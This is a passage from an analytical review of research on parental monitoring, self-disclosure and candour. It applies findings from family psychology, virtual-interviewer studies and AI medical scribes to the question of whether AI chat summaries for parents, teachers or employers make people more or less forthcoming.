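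Summaries were at a further disadvantage because every example consisted of one question and one reply, so a summary saved hardly any reading. The examples were short because parents in an early trial took three to five times as long to assess longer conversations. A parent with 40 pages of chat to read might value a summary more. The lower count for summaries therefore doesn't show that parents would choose transcripts in everyday use.

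Many parents saw that close monitoring could reduce a child's independence, but several put safety first. One parent noted that children may be comfortable asking a chatbot things they would hide from an adult because they expect that it "will not reveal" the conversation. If alerts or transcripts broke that expectation, parents might have less to read.

Only the children could say how likely that is. The researchers deferred studying how alerts and continuous monitoring affect children's sense of autonomy and their willingness to raise worries. The eight university students who tried Ma and colleagues' prototype liked reports that named the concepts they had asked about and left out the details. But they were adults talking about programming exercises, and their instructor couldn't take away their phones. A 15-year-old might want even less detail shared, or might prefer a rare alert to a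 weekly list.

Driscoll and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the child's conversations stay private by default. An alert would lead to a short talk between parent and child, and the parent would get fuller access only if the talk showed a need for it, for a stated purpose and a limited time. The child would know about each change. A family could then move between kinds of report, so a parent wouldn't have to choose one permanently. The researchers haven't tested the compromise, which depends on the alert working and the child being willing to talk.

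## How much observers learn by being told rather than by watching

Without any software, the 15-year-old's mother might learn about the quarrel because her daughter mentions it at breakfast, or because she asks why her daughter looks tired. Psychologists who study families have argued since 2000 about how much parents learn in each of these ways, and about whether watching teenagers keeps them out of trouble. The parents in their studies asked questions and set rules about evenings out, but didn't receive summaries of chats. The studies still test an assumption behind such summaries, that an observer who watches more will know more.

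### A mistake about monitoring

By the late 1990s, many researchers believed that parents could prevent delinquency by monitoring their children. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, recall a television advertisement in which a parent said, "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!" The advice rested on many studies in which teenagers who scored high on parental monitoring took fewer drugs and broke fewer rules.

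Researchers defined monitoring as something parents do, such as keeping track of where a child is and with whom, but they usually measured it by asking teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about where they went and what they did. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that such questions measure what parents know, not how they learned it. A mother who never asks would score high on monitoring if her daughter tells her everything, while a father who questions his son every evening would score low if his son tells him nothing.

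So the older studies had shown that teenagers get into less trouble when their parents know more about them, but not that parents should watch more, because parents might learn most of what they know from what their children tell them. Other researchers largely accepted this criticism. In the *Introduction* to a book on monitoring, Guilamo-Ramos, Jaccard and Dittus report that experts at a 2004 workshop broadly agreed that monitoring and knowledge differ, and that researchers typically measure knowledge. Many researchers still measure knowledge, including some whose results appear below.

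### What the Swedish studies found

Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured parents' knowledge separately from three ways of getting it: disclosure, solicitation and control. Disclosure meant the child volunteering information, and was measured with statements such as "I spontaneously tell my parents about my friends". Solicitation meant parents asking questions, both of the child and of the child's friends. Control meant rules that require teenagers to report, such as having to ask before making plans for a Saturday night.

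Parents' knowledge came mainly from disclosure. Disclosure was also most closely linked to how often the teenagers broke rules or had contact with the police. Both results held for boys and girls, in both parents' and children's answers, and whether or not the child was already in trouble. In a second paper that year, on 1,186 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, Kerr and Stattin again found that disclosure predicted parents' knowledge better than the parents' own efforts to find out.

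Stattin and Kerr also used regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others fixed. According to Kiesner (2009), when they considered disclosure together with solicitation, control, and the time teenagers spent hanging out, only disclosure had a reliable link to rule-breaking. Stattin and Kerr concluded that "tracking and surveillance is not the best prescription" for parents, and that researchers should find out what makes children willing to talk.

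However, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item in the Swedish studies' measure of disclosure measured whether teenagers told their parents things willingly. Other researchers later found that some of the items measured secrecy. A high score could therefore mean that a teenager volunteers a lot, answers when asked, or hides little. The Swedish studies show that parents learned most of what they knew from their child, but are less clear about whether the child offered it freely.

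### How large the difference is

*Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) combined 32 later studies from nine countries and territories. It reports each link as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. "Warmth" here means affection and support, and "behavioural control" covers setting rules, checking that a child follows them, and enforcing them.

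| Linked to parents' knowledge | All studies | Surveys at one time | Studies over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Warmth | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Behavioural control | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Solicitation | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. By this measure, children's disclosure accounts for about 27% of the differences in what parents know, and parents' solicitation for about 11%. These shares overlap because parents who ask more tend to have children who tell more (a correlation of 0.44). Some children may need a question before they start talking, and some parents may ask more because they usually get an answer.

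In the full set of studies, disclosure is linked to knowledge significantly more strongly than solicitation and control are, but not significantly more strongly than warmth is. In the few studies that followed families over time, the four links didn't differ significantly from one another, and the figure for warmth comes from a single study. Results also varied across the 32 studies far more than chance would explain. So Stattin and Kerr's main finding has held up, but watching and rules are not useless as sources of knowledge.

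The figures also depend on who rates the parents' knowledge. Its correlation with behavioural control was 0.47 when teenagers rated how much their parents knew, but 0.22 when parents rated themselves. Its correlation with disclosure differed less, at 0.55 for teenagers' ratings and 0.48 for parents'. Teenagers who get on well with their parents may answer every question about them favourably, which would make all the correlations look stronger than they are.

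None of these ratings shows whether the parents were right. A mother can sincerely report that she knows how her daughter spends her free time and be mistaken. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, which reviews findings from a large Swedish study, notes that parents often overestimate both what they know and how much their children tell them. A summary could make this worse if a parent feels well informed after reading it but the child has moved the important conversations elsewhere.

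### What parents do to be told

Some psychologists worried that Stattin and Kerr had made parents look powerless by suggesting that their knowledge depends on what children choose to say. Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler replied in 2004 with data from 3,998 American high-school students, 2,568 of whom they surveyed again a year later. Parents who were warm, asked questions and controlled things such as spending and dating knew more, and their teenagers were less involved in drugs and delinquency. Control was also weakly linked to the teenagers' behaviour in ways that parents' knowledge didn't explain.

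Fletcher and colleagues suggested that warm but watchful parents create a home in which children talk, but they hadn't measured disclosure, so they couldn't show that it was the connection. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, measured it in 690 Belgian pupils with an average age of 17. They also surveyed 566 of the mothers and 519 of the fathers, and got reports of friends' drug use and delinquency from the friends themselves.

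The researchers tested how closely three explanations matched the data. In the first, parenting affects what children tell their parents, telling affects what parents know, and that knowledge affects behaviour. The second adds a direct route from parenting to knowledge, for parents who see things for themselves or hear from a teacher. The third adds another direct route, from parenting to behaviour.

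The second explanation fit the data best. For pupils' answers about their fathers, the measure of mismatch (a chi-square statistic, where lower is better) fell from 108 to 17 when Soenens and colleagues added the direct route to knowledge. Adding the direct route to behaviour as well lowered it only to 7, too little to justify the 12 extra links it required. Parents did find out some things without being told, but how they treated their children had no detectable link to drug use or delinquency except through what the children told them and what the parents knew.

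Soenens and colleagues also found that pupils reported telling more to parents they described as warm and responsive. That correlation was above 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for behavioural control. Pupils reported telling less to parents who used guilt, shaming or the withdrawal of affection, which psychologists call psychological control (the correlation was −0.38 for fathers and −0.44 for mothers). A mother who responds to a topic report by asking "How could you do this to me?" is using guilt, and so the kind of control associated with the least disclosure.

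Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their much larger collection of studies. They estimated how strongly each factor predicts parents' knowledge when the others are held fixed. Disclosure was the strongest predictor (0.32), followed by behavioural control (0.25) and warmth (0.22). Solicitation added so little (0.10) that they left it out of their final model. Warmth and control also contributed indirectly, since children told more to warm parents and to parents with clear rules.

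Studies that follow the same people over time can show which came first. In *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (Willoughby and Hamza, 2011), 2,941 high-school students answered questions every year for four years. What they disclosed predicted what their parents knew later, while their parents' monitoring did not. But students whose parents controlled them more had fewer problems over time, regardless of how much their parents knew. Having fun together as a family also seemed to help, partly because students who did so more often disclosed more. Kerr, Stattin and Burk also retested their original results in 2010 with data collected over time, and the results held up.

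So rules may help even when they don't inform anyone, but researchers have found less support for asking questions. According to the review of the Swedish cohort, parents' questions gave no protection against problems, and could make things worse for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents. In an American study described by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, mothers' questions were associated with less delinquency later, but only among young teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised or who doubted their parents' right to set rules.

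### Watching as a deterrent

The best argument for watching is that it can change behaviour even when parents learn nothing from it. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that parents learn mostly by being told, but argue that psychologists went too far when they began to judge monitoring only by how much parents learn from it. In one of their examples, a parent turns on location tracking on a teenager's phone and never looks at it. The teenager may still avoid certain places because the parent *could* look.

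Aks and colleagues looked for studies that had split the effect of monitoring into two parts, to see how much of the benefit depends on parents' knowledge. The indirect part comes from informing parents. It equals *a*, the effect of monitoring on knowledge, multiplied by *b*, the effect of knowledge on behaviour. The direct part, *c′*, is the effect that remains when knowledge is held fixed. The share of the total effect that comes from parents' knowledge is *ab* / (*ab* + *c′*).

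The best of these studies followed 780 children in rural communities. Its researchers measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, knowledge the next spring, and drug and alcohol use two years after that. They estimated *a* at 0.29, *b* at −0.12 and *c′* at −0.20. The indirect effect, through knowledge, is therefore about −0.035 of a total of −0.235, or 15%. For delinquency, the indirect share was 34%. Aks and colleagues report a range of 6% to 34% across the three studies they found, and conclude that most of the effect works in some other way.

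That conclusion is stronger than the evidence behind it. Across the three studies, the direct effect was statistically significant in only four of 16 tests. Two of those four used Fletcher and colleagues' data, where the direct effect, *c′*, was positive (0.14 and 0.17). With knowledge held fixed, the teenagers whose parents monitored them more used *more* drugs and alcohol, perhaps because their parents had become suspicious. Only the other two tests, both on substance use, found a significant direct effect in the hoped-for direction. Aks and colleagues also point to nine results in Kerr and Stattin's second paper in which monitoring was still linked to how teenagers were doing with knowledge held fixed, but such links can also be in the harmful direction or come from parents' reactions to trouble.

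*How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?* (Pelham, Tapert and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, from a survey of 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15 about their parents and about alcohol and drugs. William Pelham, who led the study, is also one of Aks's co-authors. His team tested two ways monitoring might reduce substance use. Parents who monitor more might catch and punish their children more often, or the children might avoid alcohol and drugs because they expect their parents to find out.

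The study didn't support the first explanation. When a teenager had used alcohol or drugs, parents who monitored more were no more likely to know about it. But many teenagers described occasions when they had planned to use alcohol or drugs, or had the chance, and didn't because their parents got in the way or would have found out. If they had gone ahead every time, 40% more teenagers in the study would have used alcohol or drugs.

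These are teenagers' own accounts of things they didn't do, and some may have had other reasons they preferred not to give. Still, the result helps explain a puzzle in the older research. Monitoring can be only weakly linked to what parents know and still prevent some drinking, because teenagers respond to what they think their parents might discover.

This kind of deterrence would be useful for some uses of AI. A student who knows that his teacher will read a summary may decide not to have the chatbot write his essay. But in Pelham's study, the teenagers who held back didn't drink, whereas a 15-year-old who decides not to ask Meta AI about hurting herself may still want to hurt herself. A summary that deters her from asking removes a sign of danger and a chance to help her. Observers who want summaries to deter people should therefore ask whether the conversation itself does harm, as when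 a chatbot writes the essay, or only reveals a problem.

### Children with less to hide tell more

Most of these studies share a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve. Suppose that 20 of 100 teenagers drink at weekends, and that nothing their parents do or know affects whether they drink. Of the 80 who don't drink, 70 tell their parents where they spent Saturday night, since they have no reason not to. Only six of the 20 who drink tell their parents where they were.

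In a survey of these families, 76 parents will know where their child was and 24 won't. Only 8% of the first group have a child who drinks, compared with 58% of the second. Drinking has kept parents from knowing, but the results make it look as if parents' knowledge protects teenagers. Researchers call this reverse causation, and it affects disclosure even more than watching, because a teenager directly controls how much she tells.

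In four years of data, Willoughby and Hamza found that greater parental knowledge predicted fewer problems later, but that more problems also predicted less parental knowledge. Dutch research described by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall found that as teenagers got into more trouble between 13 and 16, they told their parents less and their parents relaxed their control. A survey taken only at the end would have found that teenagers who got into more trouble had less controlling parents, and a careless reader might have concluded that the lax control caused the trouble.

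A third factor can also produce this pattern. A cautious, self-controlled teenager may both drink less and talk to her parents more, without either causing the other. *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use* (Alexander, Freis and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which personality explained most of the link between monitoring and delinquency. Personality is partly inherited, so shared genes could partly explain even a strong correlation between parents' behaviour and their children's.

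Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning families to more or less monitoring, but Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use*, found that nobody had done so. Training programmes for parents reduce teenagers' substance use somewhat, but they teach parents both to monitor their children and to get on better with them, so the improvement might come from either.

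Pelham's team instead compared each family with itself over time. During the pandemic, 8,780 Americans aged 10 to 16 completed up to seven surveys, five to eleven weeks apart. The researchers subtracted each person's answers in one survey from those in the next and checked whether changes in monitoring went with changes in substance use. Anything that stays the same between surveys, such as a parent's education or a child's temperament, cancels out and can't explain the result.

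Changes in monitoring had a real but small effect on teenagers' substance use. Between one survey and the next, about 2.3% of non-users started using, and a typical drop in monitoring (one standard deviation) added 0.4 percentage points to that figure. Of those already using, 71% stopped by the next survey anyway, and a rise in monitoring of the same size added 4.4 points. In an ordinary comparison between families, however, the least-monitored tenth of teenagers were 2.7 times as likely to report substance use as the most-monitored tenth.

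However, Pelham's team measured "monitoring" by asking how often parents knew where their child was, whether the child could reach them, how often they talked about the next day's plans, and how often they ate dinner together. The team didn't ask whether parents checked up on their child, which is what most people would mean by monitoring, and talking about plans is partly disclosure. The effect was largest for the question about knowing where the child was. So the study supports the view that teenagers do better when their parents are informed and involved, but it doesn't show that surveillance is what helps.

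The study by Pelham and colleagues also can't fully exclude reverse causation. They argue, reasonably, that parents would be unlikely to give up on a child within weeks of a single drink or cigarette. But a teenager who has just tried vaping can stop talking about her plans that same evening. Her parents would then know less because she had vaped, even though their own behavior hadn't changed.

Alexander and colleagues found no such effect when they followed 670 twins, aged 14 to 17 at the start, for up to two years. An app on the twins' phones asked about alcohol and cannabis roughly every week and about parental monitoring every two months. At the start, twins whose parents knew more used less alcohol and cannabis, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.29. But over time, changes in what parents knew were not significantly linked to changes in the twins' use. Because twins share either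 all or about half of the genes that vary between people, the researchers could also look for a genetic explanation. They didn't find one, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

The two results are compatible if the effect is small and mainly concerns younger children, since Pelham's team had 13 times as many participants and most of them were younger. Alexander and colleagues also measured monitoring by asking what parents knew, which had been a well-known error for 15 years. At the start of their study, the twins' ratings of how much their parents knew had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the twins disclosed, and zero with how much the parents said they asked.

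### What carries over to summaries

None of these studies measured summaries of AI chats, which are a new form of watching. A parent who asks a question needs the child to answer, so it isn't surprising that solicitation tells parents so little. A summary doesn't require the child's cooperation at the time, so a mother can learn that her daughter has been asking about her health even if her daughter wouldn't have answered her questions. The low figures for solicitation therefore don't show that a summary would tell parents little.

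But the software can summarise only what someone has typed. The daughter told Meta AI about hurting herself, and her mother saw a vague version of this in the topic report. The information still came from the daughter, as most parents' knowledge did in the Swedish studies, but she had disclosed it to a chatbot. If she stops telling the chatbot things, her mother will learn as little from the summary as a parent whose child won't answer questions.

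Summaries also lack some of what made control useful in these studies. Parents with clear rules tell a teenager what they expect, and the teenager can argue about it. Parents who receive a weekly list of topics may never explain what they expect. A teenager who knows only that her mother will see "Health and Well-being" has to guess which questions would get her into trouble, and may avoid the whole topic.

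The findings apply less well outside families. Teachers and managers can't draw on years of affection, so warmth may do less to make people talk to them, and fear of a bad mark or a lost promotion may do more to keep people quiet. But teachers and managers usually hear little about people's private worries anyway, so they would lose less information if people became more guarded. Doctors would lose more, because much of what they need to know, such as how much a patient drinks or whether he takes his tablets, comes from the patient.

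A summary of a child's AI conversations adds to what parents know only if it reveals more than the child stops telling them because of it. That depends on how much the child was already saying. A girl who tells her mother most things reveals more than any topic summary could, including what happened on the bus and in apps the summary doesn't cover. If she resents the summary and talks less, as some teenagers do when they find a parent snooping, her mother could end up knowing less than before. A boy who tells his parents nothing can't tell them any less, but he may have the most to hide, and so the best reason to take his questions to another app.

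## What people hold back when someone else may read

If the daughter stays on Meta AI but words her questions more vaguely, her mother can't tell, because a report can't include a message her daughter decided not to send. Researchers can detect such withholding only by comparing people who believe someone will read their words with similar people who believe nobody will.

### Believing that a person is watching

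People tend to reveal more on a computer form than to an interviewer, especially about illegal or shameful things. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people open up to machines because they feel nobody is judging them. They recruited 239 adults for a spoken interview with an animated woman on a screen. She nodded, sympathised, and asked how well they slept and what they were proud of.

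The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her lines. In both groups, a person operated the interviewer in some sessions and software ran her in others, so the design separates what people believed from what was true. Afterwards, participants answered questions about how much they had feared being judged and how much they had tried to present themselves in a flattering light (impression management).

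| Average score | Believed software ran her | Believed a person ran her | Software did run her | A person did run her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |

Impression management and fear depended on whether people believed there was a human operator, not on whether there was one. Belief had an effect of 0.37 on impression management, measured in Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. For fear, the paper reports 0.75, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, which is a modest effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed in a human operator would be more fearful about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if belief had no effect.

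A daughter who thinks her mother reads the topic list may hold back just as much even if her mother never opens it. The family then loses candour without gaining any information.

Many participants hadn't absorbed what the researchers told them. Gratch and colleagues dropped everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer, at least 64 people, or more than a quarter of those recruited. They also dropped sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, so the true effect may be somewhat larger or smaller than the reported one. Real users could easily be just as confused about who reads their chats.

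The questionnaires also measured how people felt rather than what they told the interviewer. Lucas published a companion paper on behaviour the same year. According to *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), an account by Lucas's own institute, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, human observers and facial-expression software both rated people who believed the interviewer was automated as more open, including about sadness. Some of those who believed a person was listening complained afterwards. One said they "would have said a lot more stuff" without the people in the other room.

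Unlike a stranger who listens live, a mother who reads a weekly report sees it after a delay, which may help people be more honest. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that somebody will open the envelope later. But the person who opens the envelope never meets the respondent, whereas a mother sees her child soon after reading the report.

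One interview also can't show how people's answers change over months. In earlier research that Gratch and colleagues cite, patients who talked repeatedly to an animated character described themselves more flatteringly over time, while those who used a text-based system described themselves less flatteringly. Most chatbots are closer to the text-based system, so people may become less guarded with them over time.

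### When an employer keeps the answers

Unlike the person who listened from the other room, an employer can act on what it learns. After a deployment, US soldiers fill in a health form that goes into their military record, and many fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard just back from a year in Afghanistan. Each soldier answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in three settings: on the official form, on a computer form that carried a code number instead of a name, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. The researchers told the soldiers that nobody would watch the interview and that the recording would stay within the research team. Technical failures left complete results for 24 soldiers, who could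 have reported at most 72 symptoms in each setting.

The soldiers reported six symptoms on the official form, eight on the anonymous form and 19 to the interviewer. The fairest test of the reader's effect is to compare the two forms, since both asked the same questions in the same words. They differed by two symptoms, which could easily be chance. The higher count in the interview doesn't show that soldiers hide two-thirds of their symptoms from the military, because they also reported far fewer on the anonymous form, which didn't go to the military.

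Most of the extra candour must therefore have come from the interview itself. The interviewer asked "Can you tell me about any times…" where the form had yes-or-no questions, and she followed up and sympathised. She also always came after the anonymous form, when the soldiers had already thought about the questions. In a second study, Lucas and colleagues gave 126 soldiers and veterans a form with exactly the interviewer's wording. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in the interview and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap that chance could explain. Among the half with milder symptoms, however, the interview brought out about three times as many (0.53 against 0.17).

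Other evidence suggests that soldiers hold back a good deal when the military will read their answers. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger study in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official forms showed. But the anonymous answers came from the 1,712 of 3,502 soldiers who volunteered to give them, and soldiers with symptoms to report may have been more willing to volunteer. The Colorado study had only 24 soldiers, so it could have missed even a large effect. Together, the two studies leave the size of the effect quite uncertain.

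For an employer considering summaries of staff conversations, the interview result matters as much as the comparison of forms. A conversation can reveal things that a questionnaire would miss, particularly from people with mild problems, so an employer could lose some candour by monitoring and still learn more than from a staff survey. But nobody tested whether these soldiers would have told the interviewer as much if their commander had been getting a summary.

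### Passing on what people have already said

*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) reports the best-known result in favour of sharing, from a study in Japan that Lee first published with Yamashita and Huang in 2020. In the study, 47 university students talked to a chatbot every evening for four weeks. The chatbot asked about their day and, every other day, asked two sensitive questions on subjects such as family, money and depression.

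After three weeks it introduced a psychiatrist, Dr Yamamoto. It showed the students their earlier answers, two or three a day, and asked whether they would share them with him. They could edit an answer first or refuse, without penalty.

Lee also varied the chatbot's small talk. One version had none, another revealed a little about "itself", and a third revealed a lot, including how much it had learned from Dr Yamamoto.

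| | No small talk | Revealed a little | Revealed a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shared | 91.7% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Answers cut down | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| Answers expanded or clarified | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Trust in the psychiatrist (out of 7) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The students shared about 92% of their answers. Two raters scored how much information, thought and feeling each answer revealed, from 1 to 3. For feelings, 1 meant none and 3 meant feelings such as humiliation or fear. None of these scores fell significantly after the request. In the group whose chatbot revealed the most, for example, the average feelings score for sensitive answers went from 2.3 to 2.25. The students' trust in the chatbot didn't fall significantly either.

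Some of the cuts behind these averages were drastic. One student had described at length how his professor bullied and threatened him. In the version for the psychiatrist, he said only that he had been harassed, had reported it and had received some advice. A woman had told the chatbot how frightened and desperate an abusive boyfriend had made her, but she sent the psychiatrist only the fact of the abuse. Both left out how the events had affected them, which may be what a psychiatrist most needs to know.

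The more detailed the report, the more it loses when people edit themselves this way. A topic report would have the same label for either version of the woman's answer, so the observer would lose nothing from her cuts. A recap or a transcript would lose a great deal.

The overall share is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the 15-year-old told her mother 92% of what she had told Meta AI, the question about self-harm could still be in the other 8%. Students who held things back told Lee that an answer was too personal, that they didn't know the psychiatrist, or that they saw no benefit in telling him. Some didn't want to speak badly of their friends or parents. A daughter whose mother gets the report may have more reason to hold back complaints about her parents than a student talking to a psychiatrist, because her mother would see them.

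For anyone planning to monitor conversations, the study's more basic flaw is that it can't show what the students would have written if they had known on the first day that the chatbot would ask to share their answers with a psychiatrist. They gave their sensitive answers before they knew this, and the chatbot asked no new sensitive questions afterward. The 92% therefore measures how willing they were to release what they had already written.

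Some of the students' reactions suggest that they would have written less if they had expected the request. It surprised six of the 16 who had the most talkative chatbot. One was offended at first because she had thought the conversation was private, "so I disclosed a lot of secrets". The students also kept a daily journal with the chatbot, and the entries they wrote after the request come closer to writing for a known reader. The journals didn't become significantly shallower, but they were mostly about the day's mood and events, and each student could still decide what the psychiatrist would get.

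The students knew that the research team would see all their answers, because Lee had told them at the start. They confided in the chatbot anyway, and some hesitated only when it asked to pass their answers to a named psychiatrist who lived nearby. This fits the suspicion that a distant company inhibits people less than someone they know, though the surprise of a few students is weak evidence. It may also explain the differences in the table, since the students who had heard most about Dr Yamamoto trusted him most and cut the least from their answers.

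### Giving people a chance to edit

In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which some employers would regard as cheating. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. The researchers told the other two groups in advance that they could edit the conversation afterwards. For one of these two groups, software also marked details that might identify the speaker and suggested vaguer ones, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

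People who had the software's help removed more identifying details, and their answers stayed about as relevant and clear as everyone else's. Those who edited without help sometimes added new personal information instead. Li and colleagues found that all three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so asking people whether they feel protected is a poor way to measure how well they have protected themselves.

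A similar step could let a pupil remove a friend's name or correct an unfair description, such as "frustrated", before a teacher sees the summary. It would help the daughter less, because her mother already knows whose account it is. The daughter would want to remove the subject itself, and if she can do that, the report no longer serves its purpose.

Thinking that a conversation will be remembered may affect people even when no human reader is involved. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had people talk on two days to a chatbot that called itself either a stranger who would forget them or a companion who would remember them. People whose first conversation was about loneliness were more comfortable confiding in the stranger. Among those who started with hobbies, the difference in comfort was not significant,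 and people enjoyed the companion more. Cox and colleagues measured comfort and counted words but chose not to read the conversations, so the study can't show whether anyone revealed more. It does suggest that it's a bad idea to tell people someone is keeping a record just before their first difficult conversation.

No published experiment appears to have compared what people type when they are told that nobody will read their chat, that someone will read all of it, or that someone will see only a summary. Gratch and colleagues compared a live listener with none. In Li's experiment every group had the same readers, and in Lee's the request to share came too late to test this. So there is no direct evidence that people are more candid when they expect someone to read a summary rather than a transcript, though it sounds plausible.

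### Patients and AI note-takers

Clinics already use AI scribes to summarize sensitive conversations on a large scale. The doctor hears everything with or without a scribe, but the scribe adds a recording, a company that handles it, and a fuller written note that other people may read later.

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who said they had had a consultation that used an AI documentation tool. Three-quarters were comfortable with their doctor using one, and 63% said they would behave the same at a routine physical. But many said they would be more likely to censor themselves on sensitive subjects: 35.0% on mental health, 40.8% on sexual health and 51.5% on illicit activity.

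With 103 people, each of these figures could be off by nine or ten points by chance. The patients were mostly young, well educated and willing to spend an hour on a survey app for $30. The order of the topics is plausible because it matches how much harm a leaked note could do. Nearly four in five wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks, and some worried about how others might use records of women's health.

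These percentages reflect what patients said they would do. The survey mixed questions about real visits with questions about imagined ones, and nobody checked what the patients had told their doctors. Lawrence and colleagues watched 18 clinicians use the software, but they were studying how the clinicians explained it and asked for consent, so they couldn't tell what patients chose not to mention. People may overestimate how guarded they would be, because it is easy to forget a microphone once a doctor starts asking about chest pain. They may also underestimate it, because few people like to think they hide things from their doctor.

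Researchers have found that patients rarely refuse the software. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics had standard ways of telling them about it. But a patient can agree to the recording and then say nothing about his drinking. One doctor in Lawrence's study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" An observer who treats consent as a sign of candour could therefore be badly misled, whether by a patient or by a teenager who accepts an invitation to link accounts because refusing would look suspicious.

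Acceptance also depends on how much people know. In the survey, 84 of the 103 patients agreed to the software after a brief explanation, but only 57 did after a longer one that covered its AI features, where the data would be stored and which companies were involved. The longer explanation didn't change who would have access to the recording, so, as with the virtual interviewer, people responded to the readers they knew about.

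Patients with less delicate problems seem less worried. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports answers from 54 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of these, 29.6% agreed that they would be less open about their concerns with an AI note-taker running, and 44.4% disagreed. The share who agreed is higher than one might expect, since people with fractures usually have little to hide. But fewer than half had heard of the technology before, and some may have been objecting to the idea of it. People said that a guarantee that their data would be protected would reassure them most, followed by the chance to review the notes.

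Seven of the 17 family doctors in the Toronto study described earlier also thought that patients held back. None of this evidence measures how much patients withhold. Seuren, Williams and Cresswell, at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the research for *BMJ Digital Health & AI* in September 2026. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, including 13 empirical studies, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Most of the research dealt with accuracy, paperwork and time saved, and far less dealt with what patients disclose.

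The review warns that patients may be uncomfortable raising drug use, domestic violence or mental health while an AI scribe is running, and that doctors may need to offer to turn it off. The review acknowledges that its analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. That is little evidence for a technology that 40% of British family doctors in one survey were already using. Researchers have counted errors in the notes, which can be checked against the recording, but what patients hold back is harder to study because it isn't in the recording either.

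### What doctors promise teenagers

None of these studies had a parent as the reader. Doctors have faced this problem with teenagers for decades, because a 15-year-old may not mention sex or drugs if she expects her mother to hear about it.

In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues tested the effect of promising confidentiality. They played 562 California high-school students a recording of a visit to a doctor and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. The doctor promised to keep everything confidential in one version, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third.

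A confidentiality promise of either kind raised the share of students willing to talk about sex, drugs or their mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%. Most of the students who wouldn't talk without a promise still wouldn't talk with one, which is some evidence against the idea that monitoring explains most of what teenagers keep from adults.

The promise with exceptions resembles an alert, since the doctor stays silent unless something serious comes up. Of the students who heard it, 62% said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise. So even rare, well-justified reports to someone else may put off about one teenager in ten. Like the patients in New York, though, these students were predicting their own behaviour, and in their case the visit was hypothetical.

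*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002) covers a situation much closer to a topic report. Reddy, Fleming and Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. In the survey, 59% said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections.

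These girls had already chosen a clinic that didn't have to tell their parents, so they probably had more to lose than most teenagers. Some might have come back despite what they said. But the notice they were imagining would have given their parents only one fact about the visit, and nothing the girls said to the nurse. "Mental health" on a list of topics likewise gives a mother only one fact about a chat. Leaving out the details protects a teenager only if the details are all she wants to hide. Many of these girls wanted to hide the subject itself, and they couldn't do that by choosing their words carefully once they were in the clinic.

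## When monitoring leads people to hide or go elsewhere

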